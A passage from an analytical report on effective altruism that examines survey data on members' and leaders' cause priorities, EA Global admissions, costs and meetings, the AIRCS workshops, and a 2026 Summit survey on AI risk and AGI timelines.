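The change from 2022 to 2024 is harder to interpret. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, and well over a third fewer did so in 2024. If people who disliked the attention to AI were more likely to stop answering, their absence would have raised AI's average rating. The 2024 survey appears to be the latest, since a reader of Ballan's summary asks why there was none in 2025. Its results can't reflect how members have reacted to AI's progress since then.

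### What leaders say

The movement's leaders have answered their own surveys, mostly at an annual invitation-only meeting once called the Leaders Forum and now the Meta Coordination Forum. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the answers of 38 people, most of them staff at the movement's main organisations. It asked them to compare donations to four funds rather than to rank causes, so there is no separate result for AI. Twenty-three people's votes for the most cost-effective fund, with ties split, came out as follows:

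| Fund | Votes |
|---|---|
| Long-term future | 11.75 |
| Effective altruism community | 6.75 |
| Global development | 2.75 |
| Animal welfare | 1.75 |

In the median answers, a dollar for the long-term future was worth as much as ten for animal welfare or twenty for global development. Individual answers differed by up to five orders of magnitude, though. Nick Beckstead also managed both of the leading funds, so some respondents may have been judging him as much as the causes. A year later, 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) found that answers to the questions it repeated had changed very little.

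In the 2019 survey, 33 respondents divided the movement's resources for the next five years between causes, giving about 54% to the long-term future, including roughly 30% to AI. In 2024, Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, who gave AI 26.8% on average. Allowing for differences between the two lists of causes, AI's share had barely changed. Global health had risen from about 11% to 16%, and farm animals from under 10% to about 15%.

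Leaders' support for AI held steady while members' ratings of it rose. Leaders disagreed widely in 2024, with individuals giving AI anything from about 5% to 45%. They had half an hour for the whole questionnaire, and two respondents commented afterwards that they had felt rushed, so the 2024 average of 26.8% should be treated as approximate.

In the same year leaders and members also divided resources between broad categories, which allows a closer comparison:

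| Who answered in 2024 | Longtermist | Near-term, humans | Near-term, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| All members surveyed | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |

Leaders and members agreed almost exactly on how much should go to animals. They disagreed about how much should go to people who are poor or ill today and how much to the long-term future, and the highly engaged members fell between the two groups.

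### Whom do the leaders represent?

Critics have complained since 2017 that the results of the leaders' surveys depend on who is asked. Jacy Reese, who took part that year, grouped the respondents with a named employer by their organisation's focus. He counted 14 at organisations serving the movement as a whole, 12.5 at organisations concerned with the far future, 3 at those working on poverty and 1.5 at those working on animals. The halves arise because he split his own employer, the Sentience Institute, between two causes. He wrote that the result was unsurprising given this sample. He thought that groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation and the Humane League deserved to be included as much as some of the far-future organisations.

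Reese himself favoured focusing on the far future, and the survey made him more worried that he had picked up the view through groupthink. He also doubted that the votes were independent evidence, since several people might be relying on the same calculation by Nick Bostrom.

80,000 Hours answered that it had tried to include every organisation founded or led by people who identify strongly with the movement, and had listed them so that readers could judge. It accepted that GiveWell was underrepresented, because its staff had supplied only one vote and no figures. 80,000 Hours put more weight on the researchers who specialised in comparing causes, whose answers were much like everyone else's. This is a fair reply to the charge that people voted for their employer's cause, but it does less to answer Reese's worry about groupthink, since these researchers belonged to the same small network.

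The complaint arose again in 2019, when the respondents included six people from Open Philanthropy and four from Bostrom's institute in Oxford, but few from organisations that worked on poverty. Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed that the invitations probably reflected his staff's networks and assumptions. He suggested seeing the guests as people his staff had found it useful to bring together, not as a definitive list of leaders. The 2024 meeting had a different bias, because the organisers considered the movement's branding and funding when choosing whom to invite.

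The leaders' average depends heavily on who was invited, because the group was so small. If the organisers in 2024 had replaced three guests who would give 75% to longtermist causes with three who would give 25%, the average would have dropped by six points, about the same as the gap between leaders and highly engaged members.

The best-known defence of the surveys is Benjamin Todd's *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*. Todd helped to found 80,000 Hours, which had faced the same criticism about its own priorities. He argued that critics should have compared leaders with the most engaged members. About 450 of the 2,100 people who answered the engagement question in the 2019 EA Survey put themselves at the highest level, and 48% of them named a longtermist cause as the most important. Leaders that year gave such causes 54% of resources. The share for near-term causes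 was 24% in both groups, and most of the remainder was for work on the movement itself or on comparing causes.

When Todd included people at the next level of engagement, the longtermist share fell to 43%. At the middle level, the most popular causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (20%). He concluded that leaders represented the most engaged one or two thousand people fairly well, and that the main divide was between those people and everyone newer or less involved.

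Todd acknowledged that the two surveys had asked different things. One measured how many people favoured each cause, and the other measured the average share of resources people would give it. These measures can differ widely. If everyone in a group would give AI 40% of resources and each of six other causes 10%, then 100% would name AI as the top cause, but its average allocation would be only 40%. Similar figures on the two measures can therefore be a coincidence.

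The 2024 surveys are more comparable, because respondents to both gave allocations. Leaders allocated about six points more to longtermist causes than highly engaged members did, and about ten points more than members as a whole. This partly supports Todd, since the highly engaged members were closer to the leaders. But resembling highly engaged members doesn't make the leaders representative if people become highly engaged, or stop being so, because of their views on AI.

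Several commenters on Todd's post raised this. One argued that members who weren't attracted to longtermism might have stopped identifying with the movement while continuing to donate and plan their careers as before. Todd agreed that this might be happening. He thought the problem would then be that people were leaving because the core had unusual priorities, rather than that leaders were out of step with the core.

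### Are effective altruists lukewarm about longtermism?

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI alignment research, reached a different conclusion from the EA Survey's. It surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. They rated AI and other existential risks as less promising than global health and animal welfare. About 30% approved of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and 35% disapproved. A quarter thought such causes should be its main focus, and 45% disagreed. AE Studio described the community as lukewarm about longtermism.

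Moss objected that Rethink Priorities had larger samples of similar people and got the opposite result. Its survey included more than 500 people who worked for the movement's organisations and about 800 who worked directly on one of its causes. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity first. He also thought "promising" was an unclear measure of priority, because respondents can call every cause promising, or may reserve the word for young fields with room to grow.

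He thought "divided" was a better description than "lukewarm". In the 2022 EA Survey, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in the middle. AE Studio replied that its own respondents clustered around the middle, and that Rethink Priorities had itself found people unhappy about the emphasis on AI. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that a significant minority thought the movement had gone too far towards AI.

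Rethink Priorities has the stronger evidence on which causes people put first, because it asked about priority and received several times as many answers. AE Studio's question about the shift measures something else, because a person can rank AI first and still regret that the movement now has less room for other causes.

AE Studio also asked its respondents to guess how the others would answer, and they greatly overestimated enthusiasm for longtermism. People who defer to the community's opinion are therefore relying on their impression of it, which may be wrong.

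### Why do the most involved people worry more about AI?

The link between engagement and prioritising AI risk appears in several surveys. Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement, and the surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2024 show the same pattern. This may be because people become convinced about AI as they get more involved, because those who aren't convinced leave, or because people who arrive already worried about AI get more deeply involved than other newcomers.

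The averages can't tell these apart. Suppose a hundred people join, half of them favouring AI and half favouring global poverty, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 25 of the poverty supporters leave, AI supporters will make up two-thirds of those who remain, and a survey will show opinion moving towards AI. A study that followed the same people from the time they joined, including those who later left, could distinguish the explanations:

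| Explanation | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | People's own ratings of AI go up after they become more involved |
| Departure | People who rated AI low when they joined leave more often than others |
| Deeper involvement of the already convinced | People who rated AI high when they joined become more involved, and their ratings stay the same |

The EA Survey's trend compares whoever answers each year, so it can't show whether individuals have changed their priorities. The nearest substitute is to ask people about their own past. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining effective altruism. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About 23% of all respondents (54% of 42%) had therefore switched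 to that group of causes.

That number is too large for departures to be the full explanation. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that most of the leaders it surveyed had also started with global development or animal welfare and later changed their minds. But both surveys covered people who stayed, so they would miss someone who joined out of concern about malaria, heard the case for prioritising AI risk, disliked it and left.

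People can also change their focus without changing their views. One commenter on Todd's post wrote that they might look like a convert to longtermism, but were fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of their own. They suspected that others went along with longtermist views to avoid losing access to the community. Another commenter had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but hadn't known how to act on it, so their later change of work looked like a conversion even though their values hadn't changed.

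There is less evidence that people have left the movement over its priorities. Rethink Priorities asked people who were dissatisfied with the movement why they felt that way. Cause priorities came up in 22% of the answers, and too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism in 16%. These people had a motive to leave, but they were still answering surveys. Moss said members might well have dropped out over a longer period, before comparable data began in 2017. One participant in the discussion knew many more people who had adopted longtermism than had left because of it, although it is easy to lose touch with people who leave.

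Some people who were convinced from the start plainly came for a particular cause. In the survey around the start of 2024, 32% of respondents thought they would probably not have got involved if the movement had ignored the causes they cared about most at the time, while 57% thought it at least probable that they would have joined anyway. People who came for a particular cause could have been drawn by AI or by global health, but the movement gives those drawn by AI more to do. Members have pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board increasingly lists AI safety jobs. Someone who wants to work on AI can easily end up at one of the movement's organisations, while someone who cares about poverty may take a job at an aid agency and lose contact.

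The measure of engagement may exaggerate the pattern. The survey's highest level is for people heavily involved in the community, perhaps through leading a local group or working for an organisation aligned with the movement, and the level below gives attending EA Global or applying for career coaching as examples. Someone who donates half their salary to bednets but never goes to a meeting might put themselves near the bottom. One critic argued that supporters of global health therefore count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but said that other measures gave the same result. For example, people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which requires donations but not attendance, leaned towards longtermist causes more than those who hadn't.

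In 2024, the year people joined made little difference to how they divided resources, once the researchers accounted for engagement. Spending longer in the movement therefore doesn't seem to make people favour longtermist causes by itself. If involvement does change minds, the cause is more likely to be something only highly engaged people do, such as working alongside people who already believe in the risk, or going to the movement's conferences and retreats.

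## What happens at EA conferences, student retreats and workshops?

The Centre for Effective Altruism chooses the speakers and attendees for EA Global, its main conference series. Local organisers mostly run the smaller regional conferences, called EAGx, which are for a broader audience, according to the Centre's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*. In 2026 EA Global took place in San Francisco in February, London in May and New York in October.

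### Who gets in

Anyone can apply to EA Global with a short form. In *EA Global admissions bar*, the Centre's staff explain that one person reads each application and one or two colleagues look at the borderline ones. Reviewers sometimes search for the applicant online or contact a referee. They mainly look for applicants who understand the movement's ideas and can act on them in their work, or help others do so.

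Staff may reject applicants whose main plan is to meet like-minded people, or who write that they plan to start an AI safety organisation but give no details and have no relevant experience. Applicants can disagree with the movement's priorities if they show that they understand them, and staff may consider how open they seem to changing their minds. Since 2024 staff have expected less knowledge of effective altruism from people with long careers in a useful field.

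Most applicants get in:

| Year | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 92% |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% |

(The 2021 rate is unusually high because staff also invited virtual attendees.)

Several readers had assumed that the Centre was much pickier. One had been spending three hours or more on an application, and another thought the figure was insulting to everyone who had been turned down. Others asked why the Centre didn't admit everybody. Staff replied that many more unsuitable people would then apply, chance conversations over lunch would become less useful, and senior people might stop coming. They may be right, but we can't test their forecast using the approval rate, because it is about people who have never applied.

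The cost of attending also keeps some people away. In May 2022, *Apply to attend an EA conference!* (Nathan and Labenz, 2022) advertised "generous" financial and travel support. The Centre for Effective Altruism now calls its support limited, and *Travel Support* warns applicants not to make plans that depend on it. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. Another 360 people asked for support to travel to that year's Bay Area and London conferences, didn't get it and didn't come, although some may have had other reasons.

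For comparison, staff rejected about 540 applicants in 2024 (16% of 3,460). The travel budget may therefore affect who attends almost as much as admissions decisions do. An engineer in San Francisco can attend the Bay Area conference without a flight or a hotel, while a health worker from Nairobi needs both. If people who live near the AI companies are more likely to work on AI, the location will raise the share of attendees who work on AI, even though staff don't favour any cause when they read applications.

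### Size and cost

EA Global grew from 2,294 different attendees in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, according to Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) in *CEA is growing again*. They credit some of the growth to more email publicity and to moving the autumn conference from Boston to New York, and say the admissions bar stayed the same. EAGx events grew more slowly, from 2,866 people to 3,238.

London 2025 was the largest EA Global up to that point, with 1,596 attendees and a cost of about $850 per person after ticket income, according to the organisers' post *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). The net cost per person was about $1,300 across the three conferences of 2024, down from $1,900 in 2023. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* attributes the savings to cheaper venues, fewer talks and dropping two of the three dinners. EAGx events are cheaper than EA Globals. *EAGxAmsterdam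 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reports a cost of €387 per person for 517 attendees.

Six or seven places at the London 2025 conference cost as much as GiveWell estimates it takes to save a child's life with bednets. An effective altruist who takes that comparison seriously can justify the expense only if the conference changes what people do.

Attendance seems to have kept growing in 2026. In May, Solar wrote that London had already received more applications than the year before and looked likely to be the biggest EA Global yet (*David Solar's Quick takes*, 2026). Khaleej Times reported that, after the New York conference in October, Zachary Robinson of the Centre pointed to its attendance as a sign that the movement was recovering from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX.

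### The programme

London 2025 had dozens of talks and workshops. Speakers included the development economist Rachel Glennerster and Toby Ord. One panel discussed insect farming, and Arvo Muñoz Morán presented early results from a model of digital consciousness. In the closing session, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed what effective altruism has to do with AI safety. More than 400 people came to that session, and some of them had to stand.

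A session like that shows that AI is prominent, but not how much of the programme it fills. The Centre's annual figures cover attendance, cost and satisfaction, but not the share of sessions or attendees focused on AI. Staff say they have no target for the number of attendees from each cause.

The Bay Area conference of February 2024 was an exception, because the Centre limited it to global catastrophic risks. The talks covered engineered pandemics as well as AI. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (Lorenz, Burduk and Isobel P, 2024) reports that 820 people attended and 184 answered the feedback survey. Of the respondents, 37% found it more valuable than an ordinary EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable. The remaining 20% had never been to one.

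Some attendees liked having so many relevant people in one place. Others missed talking to people from other causes, or complained that AI had crowded out the other catastrophic risks.

Harling (2025), in *EAG Bay Area*, gives two reasons for dropping the restriction in 2025. About 90% of survey respondents thought they would probably have come to an ordinary conference anyway, and the Centre wanted to promote the principles of effective altruism rather than a particular cause. But the survey could only reach people who had come, so it would have missed someone working on malaria who stayed at home because of the theme. The organisers acknowledged that they might have lost experienced people from other fields.

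One reader asked whether the Centre had considered running an AI safety conference without the effective altruism name, which might attract many more people. Frances Lorenz replied that her team had looked into it quite a bit but hadn't decided whether the Centre was the right organisation to run it.

### One-to-one meetings

The organisers care more about the meetings than about the talks. Attendees use an app, Swapcard, to find people and request meetings. Harling says many organisations come to hire, and many senior people come mainly to give advice. A student considering a career in AI policy can therefore spend the weekend questioning people who already work in the field.

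Attendees at the 2024 Bay Area conference had an average of 6.7 meetings arranged through the app, up from 5.2 at the 2023 conferences. The organisers think more than 10,000 meetings probably took place at the 2025 London conference. With two people in each meeting, that would be at least twelve or thirteen per attendee, which is plausible only if the estimate includes many unplanned conversations.

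The Centre mainly measures success by the number of *connections* attendees make, meaning people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reading a draft. Respondents in the Bay Area reported about nine new connections each and thought four of them might help their work. But fewer than a quarter of attendees responded, and those who had a good weekend may have been more likely to do so.

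Talks appear to matter less. When the Centre removed a stage from its Boston conference in 2024, only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey that there were too few talks and workshops.

The Centre has published several examples of what meetings at conferences can lead to. At the Bay Area conference, a law professor met a state legislator, and they began working together on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. The same professor met somebody from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. The Centre chose these stories from a follow-up survey that only 5–10% of attendees answer, so they don't show what typically happens after a conference.

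Outside researchers also attend. MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics and progress of computing, sent eight people to London in 2026. They met staff from the World Bank, Rethink Priorities, the research institute Epoch and the UK's AI safety institute, and reported a lot of excitement about their research among people working on AI economics and AI safety (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

### Retreats and workshops

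Residential events are smaller, and participants spend much more time together. University groups take students away for a weekend of talks, discussions and shared meals. The Global Challenges Project has run three-day student workshops on existential risk, mainly from AI and biotechnology.

Students can feel pressure at such events even if nobody intends it. The organisers may also run their university group, advise them about jobs and decide whom to recommend for the next event, so a student who argues with them could lose their support. An older participant described this problem after attending one of the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in California.

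MIRI ran these workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The workshops began in February 2018 and took place about nine times a year, with around 15 participants each. Anna Salamon of CFAR hoped that participants would go on to various careers in AI safety.

In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes attending as a job applicant. He was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and had applied to MIRI in 2019 after its recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, encouraged software engineers to apply. MIRI interviewed him twice, paid him well for a two-day programming test and flew him to the workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship.

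The workshop lasted four days, with 70-minute sessions that the staff repeated for small groups. Many sessions weren't about AI. Participants practised CFAR's techniques on a problem of their own, and in an exercise called circling they tried to describe what they were feeling at that moment. One participant asked why they were spending time on this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

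Arthur's biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him think about it might have a say in whether he got one. He had to talk openly about his feelings in front of them, and fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew the result. A MIRI employee told him not to think of the workshop as a job interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI didn't want to go ahead with him for now.

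Shlegeris replied under the post that he thought Arthur had misinterpreted several things people said, but he confirmed that the workshop had decided the outcome. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but had invited him as a gamble because Arthur was very able. At the workshop he concluded that his guess was right. He agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He believed he had warned Arthur about it, but Arthur didn't remember that.

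Arthur also understood Salamon to have told participants not to discuss the details of AI risk with anyone who hadn't asked, because some people panic. Salamon answered that this was her own habit, with exceptions, not a rule, and that she wanted people to be able to take in a difficult subject at their own pace. In both accounts, she was against pressing the subject on people. Arthur himself wrote that the staff cared about the participants and that he was glad he had gone.

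Edward Kmett, a programmer well known for his work on the language Haskell, gave a more favourable account in a comment under the same post. He had been to eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI safety to the computer scientists he knew, and had very much enjoyed working with MIRI for the previous 16 months. Kmett already had the relationship with MIRI that Arthur was hoping for, which may explain much of the difference between their accounts. Another commenter thought that most participants had a strongly positive experience and that Arthur had found the situation harder than most. But this commenter had often seen the same thing at rationalist and EA gatherings, where people try to ignore how much a social event can affect their chances of a job, and he didn't know what to do about it.

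A speaker at the workshop corrected Arthur's account of a talk on simulating a worm's brain, and Arthur admitted he was alarmed by how much he had got wrong. His main complaint doesn't depend on those details, because the recruiter agreed with the facts behind it.

### Wytham Abbey

The movement's best-known argument about residential events was over Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in 2022 for about £15 million, using a grant from Open Philanthropy, and planned to hold workshops and small conferences there. Critics, including many effective altruists, thought the purchase was absurd for a movement that calculates the cost of bednets, and expected it to damage the movement's reputation.

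Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the project, defended it on the EA Forum. He argued that he had found it very valuable to spend several days with people away from their usual work, that hiring venues for this was expensive, and that the charity could sell the house later. If he was right, the cost was the upkeep plus any loss on the sale, which could be far less than £15 million. The purchase was still worthwhile only if the workshops were worth that much, and they are hard to value for the same reasons as the conferences. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

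### How can an event influence what people think about AI?

In its feedback results, the Centre most often reports whether people would recommend the conference, whom they met and whether it was a good use of their time. These questions don't cover what people thought about AI before and after. An event could still influence opinion in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies.

Admission affects the audience only by selecting who attends. Staff don't favour any cause, but they do favour people with career plans, and someone who wants to work in AI safety can describe such a plan more easily than someone who keeps an ordinary job and gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities. It is unknown whether this tilts the audience towards AI.

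The programme can suggest which subjects matter, for instance by giving AI the closing session. Some attendees at the Bay Area conference noticed the emphasis and objected to it. But nobody measured whether the talks changed attendees' views, and the muted reaction to the missing stage in Boston suggests that many people come for reasons other than the talks.

Organisers also expect attendees to have done some reading. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* describes EA Global as mostly for people with a solid understanding of the movement's core ideas. In *Proposed improvements to EAG(x) admissions process*, ES and Agarwalla (2023) point out that suitable applicants who are new to the community may not know how its members usually express themselves. An objection can then look like a gap in somebody's knowledge. At the AIRCS workshop, some participants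 could cite researchers from memory while others were new to the subject. When Arthur voiced scepticism, a MIRI employee told him that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. He joined in the discussions less than others did but didn't change his mind, so his case is evidence only of an effect on who speaks.

The people newcomers meet probably influence them more than the talks or the reading. A newcomer who has ten conversations, seven of them with people who work on AI safety, will hear far more about AI than about malaria, even if nobody tries to persuade them. They may also start to think of AI safety as a normal career. The Centre's figures show that attendees make connections, but not whether those connections change anyone's mind about AI. The EA Survey's link between engagement and concern about AI doesn't show this either.

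Organisers can also treat a disputed claim as settled. Arthur asked why the workshop had no lecture on why advanced AI was coming soon. By his account, a MIRI researcher told him that the staff didn't want to be the ones to tell everybody that they would die in the next few decades. He had to ask staff members individually for their reasons. One thought that fewer than ten breakthroughs were still needed. Another argument was that researchers would eventually succeed by simulating a brain if other methods stalled. Arthur doubted that companies or universities would pay for decades of basic research with no quick return, and he concluded that he was much more pessimistic about the future of research than most of the staff.

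The workshop did allow disagreement, though. In a talk on when advanced AI might arrive, Shlegeris compared the computing power of computers and brains, then asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought it ignored how much deliberate work it takes to make any complicated program run. He raised a smaller objection instead and kept his main one to himself, partly because he found it hard to put into words and partly because he didn't think it would help him get the job.

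Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference in 2026, told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause in the movement, but that he had been totally wrong. He didn't say whether a conference had changed his mind.

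## What happens at invitation-only leaders' meetings?

Anyone can apply to EA Global, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also runs two meetings for guests it chooses. The *Meta Coordination Forum* is for people who work on the movement as a whole, for instance by running or funding its main organisations. The *Summit on Existential Security* is for people who work on existential risk, including many of the best-known people in AI safety.

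### Who gets invited

A few dozen people go to the Meta Coordination Forum each year to discuss strategy and get to know each other. The EA Forum's entry *Meta Coordination Forum* lists founders of organisations and major donors among the attendees. CEA has run the meeting since 2016 and dropped the name Leaders Forum in 2020 to emphasise coordination instead of leadership.

The first forum had no particular topic. About 100 people were invited, and 62 came. CEA then narrowed the forum to the health and direction of the movement, and in 2019 a few of its staff drew up a list of 58 people. One employee doubted that the head of the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, would get much out of most sessions, and knew of nobody on that charity's staff with both a strong interest in the movement as a whole and relevant experience of building it. In 2023 CEA again wanted people who worked on building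 the community, and Max Dalton and other senior figures advised on strategy. Invitees included William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, Michelle Hutchinson and Zachary Robinson.

The guests don't vote on a joint plan. The organisers of the 2023 forum stressed that it was not a decision-making body and that people arrived and left with plenty of disagreements. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) describes the next year's guests as "not a canonical list" of the movement's leaders. But the guests run organisations, and each of them can act on what they heard.

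*Summit on Existential Security 2023* announced about 160 attendees for the 2023 Summit, roughly three times as many as the previous year's forum and a tenth as many as an EA Global. The Summit was residential, and much of the time was for group sessions on particular problems. CEA aimed it at professionals who worked on existential risk directly or indirectly, for example through grantmaking.

Eight advisers chose some of the guests based on the guests' work and how much they could help other attendees. CEA also widened the guest list by asking about 25 people to recommend their own contacts who were less well known in the community. Evaluations of earlier events had suggested that people further from the community's centre often gained the most.

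### Memos and votes

Before the 2026 Summit, attendees wrote memos, short papers arguing for something they thought the others should take seriously. The organisers first recommended some of the memos, but soon after the memo website opened, they began ordering them by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the risks from *aligned* AI did especially well, while some of the organisers' picks got fewer votes. An aligned system does what the people in charge of it want, so the danger is that those people use it to seize power or make an authoritarian government permanent. The programme also included talks on people using AI to take over.

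Surveys help to choose the subjects too. CEA said that brand and funding became the themes of the 2024 forum partly because attendees had named them among the community's biggest challenges. Before the 2023 forum, the organisers published a single post inviting anyone in the community to answer a questionnaire. Only 36 people replied, and the organisers sent a summary of the replies to the forum's invitees. Guests therefore have much more say in the subjects than other community members do.

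### What the 2026 Summit's guests expected

In February 2026 the organisers asked Summit attendees about existential risk, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and where the community should put more resources. They defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

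| Question | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The average risk estimate was 34%, well above the median, because nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

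The question about risk combined extinction and disempowerment, and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control, though they thought the future might not be bad as a result. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after humans in their current form were gone. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

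A person's estimate can be several times higher for disempowerment than for extinction. When readers discussed the results, Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited for MIRI, gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Together these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover (0.35 × 0.25). The Summit's median of 25% should therefore not be read as the probability of human extinction.

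Respondents agreed more about when AGI will arrive. Almost three-quarters gave it at least an even chance by the end of 2035, and 22% gave it that chance by 2030. The definition of AGI also covers the work of builders, barbers and waiters, so several respondents would have given earlier dates for work done on a computer. One thought robots would be the limiting factor. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

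A reader pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about today's AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. Another compared the answers with the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 2,778 published researchers as respondents. This reader estimated from a graph that the middle half of the dates researchers gave for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But the researchers answered more than two years earlier, and they were asked about the automation of all tasks or occupations, not 90% of roles. Both differences would push their dates later, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from whom CEA invites.

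### More work on human takeover

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures", meaning efforts to make the long-term future go well rather than only to prevent a catastrophe, scored +0.51.

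Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against everyone's wishes, scored −0.14, a small lean towards "less". This is the risk that alarmed Yudkowsky and persuaded Karnofsky, and the organisers found the result surprising. The average across the 59 people would have been about zero if eight of those who answered "less" had wanted no change. Most of those who wanted less expected AGI after 2032, while people who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

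The question was about the next dollar, which may do more good on a neglected problem, so answering "less" doesn't mean a respondent thought the problem unimportant. One respondent said they had based their answers mainly on which problems seemed most neglected.

The same applies to the answers about which fields most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 fields. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered.

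The organisers' report on the survey also lists points of broad agreement at the Summit, including that AI safety is short of talented people, not money, and that companies' voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight. It records disagreement about how well alignment is going, and about whether getting AI systems to do the alignment research is a plan or just a hope. These points are drawn from themes in the memos, so the report gives no numbers for them. People who choose to write a memo may well have stronger opinions than those who don't, so a recurring theme isn't necessarily something most attendees believed. One reader nevertheless picked out the shortage of talent as a main finding.

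Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of this report. The organisers say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. Such checks work well for averages and percentages, but it is harder to check whether a summary of dozens of memos covers the right themes, because a reader would have to reread them all to notice what was missing. People also make mistakes. CEA's staff deliberately wrote up a 2023 survey of AI safety experts without a language model, and their report gives the number of respondents who held a certain view as about four in one place and about five in another.

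### Is it the field's view?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who was on the guest list for the 2023 forum, objected to how the organisers presented the results. He said the organisers invite people partly for agreeing with a certain set of ideas, give them memos by central proponents of those ideas, poll them, and then announce what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. He associated the ideas with the movement's shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He found the exercise somewhat useful, but guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

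Kulveit was also unsurprised by the result for misaligned AI. He suspected that some respondents had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to vote for less of something. If so, the average mixes answers to two different questions.

The organiser who replied thought it fair for an event about existential risk to select people who worry about it. The organiser accepted that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos and the programme, but thought many had probably answered before that. The organiser also said that attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' recommendations. Disagreements over resources that the organiser had already heard had partly prompted the survey, so many attendees would have had opinions beforehand. The organiser concluded from the survey that leaders hold a wide range of views.

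The risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, which supports that last point. The argument about votes is weaker because it addresses the complaint that organisers pushed certain memos, but not the complaint about who was there to vote. Comparing early answers with late ones could settle the question of timing, but the organiser didn't have the full data to hand when replying.

Another commenter thought the organiser had misread Kulveit, because several groups worry about existential risk without sharing the outlook he described. The commenter listed people around MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people at Anthropic, and a looser group, including Kulveit and the commenter, who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups had been decently represented.

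This commenter worried instead that a survey of a gathering as large as the Summit mixes the answers of each group's few real thought leaders with those of many less influential people. They suggested that a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score on that test.

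CEA could address Kulveit's objection by inviting a broader range of people, and the commenter's by counting fewer people, chosen for how much they disagree. It could also respond to both by publishing each group's results separately, although the figures for groups of five or ten would be very rough. The survey is good evidence of what 59 people in this network thought in February 2026. Many of them had read the same arguments, so the survey is weaker evidence that those arguments are right.

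### Should AI safety separate from effective altruism?

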